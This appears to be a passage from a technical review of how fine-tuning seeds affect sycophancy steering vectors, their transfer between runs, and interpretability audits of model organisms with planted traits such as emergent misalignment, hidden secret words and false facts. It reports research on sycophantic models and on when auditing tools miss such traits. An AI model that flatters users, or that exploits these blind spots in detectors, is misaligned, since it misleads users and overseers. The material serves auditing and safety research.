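| Approval-seeking and conflict avoidance in Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
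| Factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The same difference between seeds would look like serious instability in Llama but hardly matter in Gemma-3-12B. A model may therefore have stable sycophancy directions even if the cosine between its seeds is low, and seeds with a high cosine may still have learned different mixtures.

A shared generic component can also raise the cosine between seeds. If both seeds in the agreement and praise example also had a generic component of length 4, at right angles to a and p, their cosine would rise from 0.47 to (8 + 16)/(17 + 16), or 0.73. A reader could mistake this for fairly good agreement about sycophancy, when much of the similarity comes from the generic component.

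Runs with different seeds could end up with different mixtures because they learn at different speeds, as Schreiber and Goldstein's runs seemed to. If one run learns praise early and another agreement, stopping both at the same step could produce different mixtures, and longer training might remove the difference. The mixtures could also differ permanently if the training file doesn't determine the balance between praise and agreement.

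With enough seeds, researchers could tell a varying mixture from random error. If seeds differ only in the proportions of the same two components, their directions all lie in one plane, so two principal components would account for nearly all the differences. Independent errors would spread over many dimensions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a similar pattern, in which individual features varied with the seed but the spaces they spanned recurred.

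A more direct test would extract each component separately. Researchers could compare answers that differ in agreement but contain the same amount of praise, then answers that differ in praise but take the same position. As in any comparison that uses the same answers for every model, they would have to subtract the direction that those answers produce in the base model. In the example, the first comparison would give 4a for seed 1 and a for seed 2. These have a cosine of 1, and their lengths would show that seed 1 had learned agreement more strongly.

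All three studies of sycophancy's components analyzed released models instead of fine-tuning one model with several seeds. They show that sycophancy can have separable components, but they don't show whether changing the seed changes the mixture of components that a fine-tuned model learns.

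## What seed variability means for steering

Suppose the researcher who used seed 1 adds their sycophancy direction to the model's activations, and the model flatters users even more. They might conclude that the vector changes the model's behavior, that it is how the model represents sycophancy, or that it will also work on the model trained with seed 2. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
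|---|---|
| The vector changes the behavior | A larger change than with no steering or with random vectors of the same length, while the answers stay coherent |
| The vector is how the model represents the trait | Signs that other vectors do not work equally well, and that the model uses this one when nobody is steering it |
| The vector will work on another run | A test on models trained with other seeds |

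Evidence for the claim about behavior is fairly easy to get, but it requires controls, because random vectors also change the scores. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the average effect of three random vectors on sycophancy ranged from −3.6 to +4.0 points across comparisons, and one random vector raised the score by 7 points. A 5-point increase from a steering vector is therefore very weak evidence for the claim.

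Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, also used a stricter control. They took the answers that produced each steering vector, shuffled the labels marking which ones showed the trait, and recomputed the difference of means. In OLMo-3-7B, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the random and shuffled ones. At one steering strength, the real vector raised sycophancy by 42.5 points, while the controls mostly lowered it.

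### The argument that steering vectors are not unique

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that no effect on behavior, however large, can show that a vector is how the model represents a trait. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small change to the activations has a roughly linear effect on the output. If o is the list of scores the model gives to possible next tokens, then o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv. Here α is the steering strength, and the matrix J, called the Jacobian, holds the sensitivity of each score to each entry of the activation h.
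2. The output does not respond to some directions. There is a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, and all such vectors together form the null space of J.
3. It follows that J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Since any multiple of v₀ would also do, infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well.

For example, suppose the output depends only on the first of two activation entries, so J = (1, 0). The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both change the output by 3, although their cosine is −0.28. If seed 1 produced the first vector and seed 2 produced the second, either would work on both models. A low cosine between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector will fail to transfer.

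The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its premises. The architecture doesn't guarantee that J has a null space, because these models have far more possible tokens than activation entries. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that J has a low effective rank, meaning that a few directions account for most of its effect. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) supports this. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 activation entries, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. People usually steer in the middle layers, where the effective rank is presumably between those two values.

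But even when the effective rank is low, the other directions can still have a small effect. If the output is 100 times less sensitive to v₀ than to v, adding v₀ at the same length as v will hardly change the output, while adding 100v₀ will change it as much as adding v does. Many vectors can then be nearly equivalent, but the infinite family in step 3 requires an exact null space.

### Whether one null space serves all prompts

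J also depends on the prompt, but Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt. Suppose activations have two entries, and the output depends only on the first entry for one prompt and only on the second for another. J has nonzero vectors in its null space for each prompt, but none are in both null spaces. Adding (0, 1) to the activations would leave the output unchanged on the first prompt but change it on the second.

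Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, estimated how many dimensions matter across general text. They considered the average of JᵀJ over prompts, whose null space contains only directions that have no effect on any prompt. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated that about 1,990 of the 2,304 dimensions (86%) matter.

If that is right, the shared null space still allows infinitely many equivalent vectors, but only about 14% of a random vector's squared length would lie in it. Most random differences between two seeds' vectors would then affect the output on some prompts. However, the estimate is very rough. Sarkar and Deka inferred it from the features of sparse autoencoders, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, with the upper end exceeding the number of dimensions in the layer. Another of their measures gave about 280, which would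 leave 88% of the space with almost no effect on the output.

### Testing the argument in real models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Classifiers scored the steered answers for each trait. The researchers compared pairs of vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between their average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

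| Vectors compared | Cosine | Cohen's d, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| v, and v plus a random perpendicular vector (10 tries) | Not given | 0.12 on average in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen |
| v, and v plus a random perpendicular vector (50 tries) | Not given | 0.08 to 0.29, depending on trait and model |
| Difference of means, and first principal component | −0.54 to 0.32 | At most 0.25 |

The perpendicular vectors in the first two rows had length 1, but the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 6 degrees, so the scores would barely change whether or not the model had a null space.

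In the third row, two sentiment vectors for Llama had similar scores (d = 0.19) despite a cosine of −0.54. The null-space argument allows this, as the example with (3, 4) and (3, −4) shows. A simpler explanation is that neither vector did much. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the two steered models with each other but gave no effect size against the unsteered model for these pairs, so the vectors could have been equally effective or equally ineffective.

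The sign of the principal component is another reason for suspicion. Principal component analysis finds a line, so −v is as valid a result as v. If v makes the answers more positive, −v should make them more negative, so both could match the difference of means only if steering had almost no effect.

A further test measured next-token scores directly, using perpendicular vectors as long as v. Adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as adding v had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama, so these vectors were clearly not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding a perpendicular vector moved the scores less than replacing v with a random one did, about 0.7 times as far in Qwen. But geometry alone predicts this ratio. Two perpendicular vectors of length L are √2 × L apart, while adding one to the other is a move of only L, so the expected ratio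 is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the size of the null space has a similar problem. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that the activations varied along only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would look empty in any model with that many dimensions. The model may also respond strongly when pushed in a direction along which its activations rarely vary. They acknowledge that they did not check whether this empty space matches the null space of J.

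Equivalence also seemed to fail in one experiment. On prompts like those used for extraction, adding a perpendicular vector sometimes gave a d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so extra noise would normally make it smaller.

These experiments support the conclusion that quite different vectors can get similar trait scores, which is weaker than what the theory supports. The vectors may still differ in their other effects. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed the direction that should change a verb's form, such as "run" to "running", with the least effect on other predictions. The usual difference-of-means direction could make the same change, but in three models it disturbed other predictions by a median of 1.4 to 2.2 times as much.

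*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides better evidence against a unique vector. The researchers trained the steering vector itself and left the model frozen. In one task, they trained vectors to make the model treat a meaningless codename as a particular function, such as division by four. Five training runs for the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The model was identical each time, so the differences came entirely from training the vector. This randomness could look like an effect of the fine-tuning seed, so anyone comparing fine-tuning seeds should avoid trained steering vectors or train several for each model.

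### How closely extraction methods agree within one model

A difference of means involves no such training, but it depends on the texts used to compute it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" direction from OLMo-3-7B three times, once using continuations of a description of an evil character, once using dialogues and once using short stories. The pairwise cosines between the three vectors were below 0.5, and the same was true in a second model, Apertus-8B.

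All three vectors nevertheless raised the average evil score from its baseline of 1.6 out of 100, by 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points respectively. The story vector even worked better on dialogue prompts than the dialogue vector did. But the vectors produced different kinds of evil. The description vector more often led to characters who lashed out when challenged, and the dialogue vector to characters who justified harm on moral grounds. The low cosines therefore seem to reflect real differences in content as well as directions that don't matter.

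Disagreement within a single model is a useful yardstick for disagreement between seeds:

| What changed, with the model held fixed | Cosine between vectors |
|---|---|
| The AI judge that selected the answers | 0.93 or higher |
| The sample of answers (100 or more pairs) | Above 0.9 for most traits |
| The format of the texts | Below 0.5 |
| Difference of means or principal component | −0.54 to 0.32 |

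The figure for samples comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), which compared the vector from 500 answer pairs with vectors from subsets of those pairs. The figure slightly overstates the agreement between samples, because each subset is part of the set it was compared with.

If two seeds' sycophancy vectors have a cosine of 0.9 when extracted from the same prompts, changing the seed alters the vector only about as much as drawing a new sample. At 0.5, it alters the vector about as much as switching from descriptions to dialogue. That is a large change, but two vectors this far apart can both steer the model, as the evil vectors show. If the two researchers had used different formats, we could learn almost nothing about the seed's effect from a cosine of 0.5.

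Methods that look for sycophancy in the weights are also noisy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) selected the individual weights most involved in sycophancy, then repeated the selection on the same model with new examples. The selections overlapped by an average of 70% in Qwen2.5-7B and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. Selections from two different fine-tuning runs are unlikely to overlap more than that.

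### Checking that there is a direction to compare

Comparing directions across seeds makes no sense if the extracted directions are only noise. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, developed a protocol that can detect such noise. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time.

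The researchers looked for a direction that separated these cases from those in which the model held firm, using the activations just before its second answer. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen capitulation scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal to budge. Guessing gives 0.5. The protocol had four parts:

1. Compute the direction from all but one question, test it on the question left out, and repeat for every question.
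2. Shuffle the labels within each question and rerun the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
3. Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, namely whether the prompt contains any pushback.
4. Accept the direction only if its AUROC is at least 0.70 and clearly above the shuffled results.

In a pilot with 52 examples, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With 1,536 dimensions and so few examples, a difference of means can separate almost any labels.

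| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Best AUROC on held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| AUROC for the presence of pushback | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed the 0.70 test. If someone had extracted "capitulation directions" from several seeds of these models without running this test, the directions would have been mostly noise, and the low cosine similarities between them would have looked like seed variability.

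The result is limited to two small models and one token position. Aamir and Bin Adil decided in advance to run steering tests only if a direction passed, and none did, so they never tested steering. The connection between detecting a trait and steering it is looser than they suggest by treating detection as a prerequisite.

### Detecting a trait and changing it

A probe is a direction used to detect a trait, by taking its dot product with the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared probes with steering vectors in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions

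w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ describes how much the activations vary among examples with the same label. When λ is very large, w points along the difference of means. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

Suppose the difference of means, Δμ, is (1, 1), and the activations have a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. With λ at zero, w points along (1/9, 1). This makes w a better detector than Δμ because it gives the noisy entry little weight, but its cosine with Δμ is only 0.78.

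Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same side effect on neutral text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection was never the best for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Two fine-tuning seeds could therefore share a steering direction and still have different probes. This would happen if fine-tuning changed the covariance Σ but not the difference of means Δμ, since the best probe depends on both. To learn whether a vector will steer another run, researchers should compare the runs' differences of means and then test them by steering.

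### Moving a vector to another model

Several studies have moved steering vectors between models, though not between fine-tuning seeds. The closest case is probably Moskvoretskii and colleagues' transfer from a base model to its chat version. Vectors extracted from OLMo-3-7B during pretraining still steered the model after all of its later fine-tuning. Even the earliest vectors worked, although their cosine similarity to the final base model's vector was only about 0.3. If a base model's vector still works after that much training, it will probably also work on several short fine-tunes of that model.

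Transfer can be partial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, then exchanged them between versions of the same model. Vectors trained on a chat or math version gave the base model 28% to 74% of the improvement that its own vectors did.

Steering vectors are much harder to transfer between separately pretrained models, because those models lack a common coordinate system. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took vectors for sentiment and two other properties from one pretraining seed of Pythia-70m and added them unchanged to other seeds. They disturbed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. The vectors clearly did not have the same effect across seeds, although this comparison measures only the size of the disturbance, not whether the text became more positive. The activations matched well after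 a rotation, which suggests that the seeds had learned similar content in different coordinates.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, dealt with this problem by learning a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They used it to carry a refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests, between 11 models from five families. Their measure of success was

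recovery = (effect of the carried vector) / (effect of the target's own vector)

where each effect is the change from no steering. A map learned from ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. Adding harmful and harmless requests to the map's training data, without labels, raised this to 102%, while random vectors recovered at most 1%.

The 102% recovery is less surprising than it looks, because a map that is accurate on harmful and harmless requests will turn the source model's difference of means into something close to the target's own. Recovery was 88% when the added requests came from other datasets, which is a more demanding test. Armstrong and colleagues used five seeds to redraw the prompts and random controls, but they did not retrain any model.

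In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probes transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target's above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs. Nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the criteria set in advance, so this is only a tendency. Still, a vector that detects sycophancy in another run may not change it.

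The cosine similarity between steering vectors also doesn't predict whether they will transfer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) extracted vectors from several datasets to make models acknowledge hints they had used. In Gemma-3 12B, one vector worked on the other datasets even though it didn't align with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets aligned moderately but had little effect on most of the datasets. Vectors can also affect a different model in unexpected ways. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing one model's misalignment direction from another model made the second model worse.

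### Contrastive weight steering

Steering can also work by editing the weights. Contrastive weight steering, introduced in 2025, is built on the subtraction of opposite fine-tunes described earlier:

1. Use a system prompt to make a model answer simple questions sycophantically, and another to make it answer them without sycophancy.
2. Remove the system prompts from both sets of conversations.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the original model on each set with LoRA, giving the weights θ₊ and θ₋.
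4. Subtract to get the direction w = θ₊ − θ₋.
5. Add a multiple of w to the weights of the original model, or of another model fine-tuned from it. A negative multiple should reduce sycophancy.

In the paper that introduced weight steering, the sycophancy test questions differed more from the training questions than those in earlier steering studies did. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering worked better, particularly at changing the content of the answers as well as their tone.

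They found a similar result in a model fine-tuned on greatest common divisor problems. In the training data, the user suggested an answer that was always right, so the model could learn to trust the user instead of doing the calculation. In the test, the user's suggestion was always wrong, and weight steering reduced the resulting errors more than activation steering did.

These experiments compared steering methods, and the developers did not report whether a new seed would produce the same w. With LoRA, it probably would not, for the reasons given earlier, but w might still work on a model from another run. In the earlier example, seed 1's update has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and seed 2's has rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). Subtracting seed 1's update from seed 2's model leaves an update with rows (−3, 3) and (−4, 4). This update outputs zero for any input whose two numbers are equal, so the trait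 is gone. For the unusual input (2, 0), however, it outputs (−6, −8), an effect that neither run was meant to produce. A weight direction from another seed could therefore pass an ordinary test and still have side effects on unfamiliar prompts.

### The missing test

None of these studies extracted a steering vector from one fine-tuning seed and used it on another. The test would be fairly simple:

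1. Fine-tune a model for sycophancy with at least five seeds and the same data, and check that every run learned the trait to a similar degree.
2. Extract a difference of means from each run and from the base model, with the same texts, layer and token position. Confirm on held-out questions that each one is more than noise.
3. Scale all the vectors to the same length and apply each to every run, along with several random vectors.
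4. Measure sycophancy, the quality of the answers and the side effects on neutral text.

The fine-tuned models are already sycophantic, so adding a vector may have little room to increase the trait. Subtracting it would be more informative. Suppose the model from seed 2 accepts 80% of users' false claims, and the researchers obtain these results:

| Vector subtracted from seed 2's activations | False claims accepted | Recovery |
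|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0 |
| Seed 2's own | 30% | 1 |
| Seed 1's | 35% | 0.9 |
| The base model's | 40% | 0.8 |
| Random | 78% | 0.04 |

Seed 1's vector steers seed 2 well here, but the base model's vector works almost as well. Most of the transfer would therefore come from a direction that existed before fine-tuning rather than from anything the two runs both learned. To isolate what they learned, the researchers could subtract the base model's vector from seed 1's before rescaling, then steer seed 2 with the remainder.

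Recovery would be most useful alongside the cosine between the two runs' vectors:

| Cosine | Recovery | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The seeds share a direction that affects the trait |
| Low | High | The vectors differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the trait, or the trait has several effective directions |
| High | Low | The small part that differs is what matters, or the later layers of the two runs respond differently |
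| Low | Low | The seeds use different directions, or the vectors are too noisy |

The split-half comparison described earlier would measure how noisy the vectors are. If they are reliable but recovery is still low, one could learn a linear map between the two runs from ordinary text and apply it to the vector. If fine-tuning only moved the direction, the mapped vector should work where the original failed.

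Low recovery would be a fairly small problem for a developer, who could extract a new difference of means after every run with only a few hundred answers and no training. It would matter more for published vectors, which other people might apply to their own fine-tunes without checking that the vectors still work.

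## What seed variability means for auditing

Unlike developers, auditors often don't know which trait to look for. They examine a finished model and try to work out from its internals what it learned. How much the seed matters depends on what they conclude:

| Conclusion | What it assumes about seeds |
|---|---|
| The model has an unusual trait | Little, since a large unexplained change in this model is evidence in itself |
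| The trait is sycophancy | A direction that indicated sycophancy in earlier models indicates the same thing in this one |
| The model is not sycophantic | Whatever the seed, sycophancy would take a form that the auditor's tool can detect |

How much seed variability matters also depends on the auditing tool. Some auditors take a fixed detector, such as a sycophancy direction, from a model organism and apply it to the model they are auditing. This works only if the two models have similar directions for the behavior. Others repeat the analysis on each new model, for example by comparing it with its base model. This requires every fine-tuning run to leave a readable trace, but the traces can differ between runs.

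### A detector built on one run

Suppose an auditor extracts a sycophancy direction from the seed 1 model, scales it to length 1, and uses it as a probe on another model. Honest answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor flags any answer that scores above 2, including about 2% of honest ones.

In the seed 2 model, sycophantic answers shift the activations by 4 along that model's own direction. If the two directions have a cosine of c, the detector picks up a shift of only 4c:

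| Cosine between the directions | Shift the detector picks up | Sycophantic answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 12% |

Averaging over many answers would make a small shift easier to see, but it would also make small differences unrelated to sycophancy easier to see between models.

Misses of this kind make negative results much less reliable but barely affect positive ones. Suppose half of all audited models are sycophantic, and a detector flags 98% of those and 2% of the rest. A flagged model then has a 98% chance of being sycophantic, and an unflagged one has a 2% chance. Now suppose 30% of seeds produce sycophancy along a different direction, where the detector catches only 12% of cases. The chance that a flagged model is sycophantic falls only to 97%, but the chance for an unflagged model rises from 2% to 22%.

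Building the detector from several seeds helps up to a point. If every pair of seeds has a cosine of 0.5, the average direction from ten seeds has a cosine of about 0.67 with a new seed's direction. The detector in the example would then flag 76% of sycophantic answers instead of 50%. Even with unlimited seeds it would flag only about 80%, because no average contains the seed-specific part of the new model's direction. A detector that takes the cosine between a LoRA update and a known weight direction would probably do worse, because the cosine between seeds in the math experiment was 0.07.

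Researchers do not appear to have built a trait detector on one fine-tuning seed and tested it on others. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* reports the closest result, that swapping linear readouts between seeds barely reduced accuracy. This is encouraging, although the readouts predicted brain activity, not a behavioral trait. Auditors could also take the direction from the base model, so it doesn't depend on any fine-tuning seed. Nadaf took a persona subspace from the original model, and removing it during training prevented emergent misalignment with all three seeds.

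### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Auditors who have the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned model to look for what changed, without a direction from an earlier run. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

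Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences at each position.
3. Find which words each average difference makes the model predict, then use the difference as a steering vector and read what the model writes.

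For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about methods for baking cakes.

An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also send up to five prompts to both models. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The standard was lenient, since for the misaligned models the agent only had to notice either the topic or the bad advice. The agent with the results gave a fairly detailed description for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

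This method computes its vector from texts unrelated to the trait, so the vector captures the shift that fine-tuning adds to almost any input, not a trait direction. A difference of means would cancel that shift. Even if the vector were similar across seeds, a trait direction might not be.

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift and replaced it with the same component from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, while the loss on ordinary text fell in two.

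If overfitting is the cause, the shift should recur with every seed, because the common subject is a property of the data. The researchers ran the agent five times on each organism, which measures how much the auditor varies but doesn't test whether the shift recurs when training is repeated with a different seed.

The trace also weakens when the training data are more varied. It weakened substantially when Minder and colleagues mixed 4,000 web texts into 40,000 documents containing false facts, and after they added 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 were enough to remove the trace, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. If an auditor finds nothing with this method, the model may therefore still have a trait that it learned from varied training data.

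### The same trait from different training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how much an audit depends on how researchers make the model organism. They trained 61 organisms from two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless traits: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

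Each trait was produced with seven training methods. Six of these fine-tune a finished chat model using DPO, example conversations or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, puts the trait into the preference data from the model's original training, where it affects less than 2.5% of the examples. This is closer to how a developer might introduce a trait by accident, and it involves far more training. One integrated DPO model with the submarine trait was trained on about 385,000 examples, compared with 368 for a version made by fine-tuning the finished chat model with DPO.

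A stronger trait is easier to find, so the researchers tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until all the methods produced a given trait about equally often. In OLMo, the rates were roughly 30% for the baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. Almost all the OLMo and Gemma versions used in the main comparisons came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version, which is a loose match for a weak trait. The OLMo versions recommended Italian food between 9.2% and 14.5% of the time, up from 3.0% before training, so the strongest had gained nearly twice as much of the trait as the weakest.

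The researchers then tried to detect the traits with four methods:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **Steering** adds the difference between the organism's activations and the original model's, as in the study by Minder and colleagues.
- **The logit lens** converts that difference directly into predicted words.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same, but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

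The results varied widely with the training method. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models, each on conversations written by an organism or by a model prompted to show the trait, and these were usually harder still to read. The table gives the average share of attempts in which activation oracles led to the right trait:

| Models | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
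| Integrated DPO organisms alone | 10.8% |
| Students of organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO was usually among the hardest training methods to detect. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the trait, the base model and the detection method. A tool that detects the trait in 41% of one set of model organisms and 6% of another, with traits of similar strength, has no single detection rate that an auditor could apply to an unknown model.

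Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in Szablewski and colleagues' study. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, but mixing weakened the false facts somewhat in their study, whereas Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the trait. The studies also used different detection methods, and mixing did tend to make the traits harder to find with the logit lens, which is closer to the method Minder and colleagues used.

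### Retraining with a new data order

To check that these differences were not due to chance in training, Szablewski and colleagues trained OLMo on the baking facts with three data orders for each of the seven methods. The trait was fairly stable across the 21 models. The widest gap among three models trained with the same method ranged from 23.0% to 29.7%, which could plausibly come from the random sampling of answers. The scores for activation oracles, steering and the logit lens also changed little in almost every set of three, and where they did change, they varied much less than they did between training methods.

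This is the most direct evidence that an audit can give similar results on models that differ only in the seed. But the baking facts were generally hard to detect with any training method, so most scores were already near the bottom of the scale and a new data order couldn't lower them much. The researchers acknowledge this and say they lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other traits.

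These were full fine-tunes, so the seed controlled only the order of the data. Many other model organisms use LoRA, where the seed also controls the adapter's random initialization.

The logit lens score can be stable even when the directions aren't, because it adds up the probabilities of all words that a judge considers relevant to the trait. If one data order shifted the activations toward "cake" and another toward "oven", the two scores could be identical even if the shifts were at right angles. High scores would show that both shifts relate to baking, but not that a detector built from one would work on the other. The experiment therefore supports repeating an analysis on each new model much more than it supports reusing a direction.

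### Finding sycophancy in the weights

An auditor could also try to read a trait from the weights without running the model. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could do this for sycophancy. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models on questions in which the user suggests an answer. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggestion. Both models in a pair had the same seed and saw the same questions in the same order. On test questions, the sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest ones accepted a wrong suggestion 16% to 23% of the time.

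Claude received the weights of both models under neutral labels and a programming tool, but could not run either model. It had two attempts at each pair and picked the sycophantic model all six times. In the original study by Takehi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts on that study's Gemma models. Guessing would produce four wrong answers about one time in 16, so Astra's result is consistent with guessing.

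Claude calculated, from the weights alone, how strongly each attention head would copy an answer label such as "B" from the prompt to the output. In one model of each pair, heads in the later layers copied labels much more strongly. Claude reasoned that a model trained to repeat the user's choice would need to copy labels.

If each attempt were an independent guess, the probability of six correct answers would be (1/2)⁶, or 0.016. But in both attempts on each pair, Claude examined the same two models and pointed to the same attention head. Kundu therefore also counts by pair. The probability of guessing all three pairs correctly is (1/2)³, or 0.125, so the result is weak evidence. The six attempts give some evidence of how reliably Claude reads these particular models, but the sample is only three for judging whether it could read newly trained ones.

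From the weights, Claude named a different head for each pair. The heads for the first two pairs were in the last layer, and the head for the third was in the layer before it. If the pairs had different seeds, this would suggest that label copying recurs across seeds but changes location, so an auditor should look for the mechanism rather than a particular head. Kundu did not test whether removing these heads would stop the sycophancy, so their role is uncertain.

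The task was also easier than a real audit. The prompt told Claude that one of the two models was sycophantic, so it only had to choose between them, not decide whether the trait was present. The shared seed removed most of the unrelated differences between the models, much as a shared A does when researchers subtract opposite fine-tunes. Claude also had the models' vocabulary and embeddings, which Astra may not have had. The sycophancy was limited to copying a suggested answer, whereas in chat models it can consist of several separate behaviors.

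### How many seeds are enough

Three successes out of three sound convincing, but they exclude very little. If a tool fails on a fraction p of seeds, the probability that it works on all of n randomly chosen seeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds tested, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
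|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A tool that worked on three seeds could therefore still fail on more than half of all seeds, since the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%. Treating Claude's six attempts as six independent models would lower that bound to 39%, although nobody had trained any more models. A single failure also raises the bound a lot, from 26% for a tool that works on all ten seeds to 39% for one that works on nine of ten.

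The same arithmetic applies to the three data orders in the experiment by Szablewski and colleagues. Even if one training method's three scores are similar, most other data orders could still give a different score. Pooling all 21 models would give a much tighter bound, but only if data order matters equally for every method, and a few of the sets contained outliers.

The bound applies only to new seeds with the same base model, data and training recipe. Testing 59 seeds of a LoRA organism would provide almost no evidence about a model trained with integrated DPO. The training method changed the scores far more than data order did, so an auditor with the budget for 20 organisms would probably learn more from five seeds of each of four recipes than from 20 seeds of one.

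### Training noise and sampling noise

Many audit results are scores, such as the share of false claims a model accepts. The error bar on a score usually covers sampling noise, meaning how much the score would change with different test questions. It leaves out training noise, meaning how much the score would change if the developer retrained the model with a new seed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one of their Greek reasoning models with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points and the range was 7.7 points, while they estimated the sampling error at ±3.4 points. The range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had been trying to interpret.

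Adding test questions does not reduce training noise. If ±3.4 points is a 95% interval, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the combined standard deviation is √(4.4² + 1.7²), or about 4.7 points. Using four times as many questions would reduce this only to 4.5, while averaging four seeds on the original questions would reduce it to 2.8.
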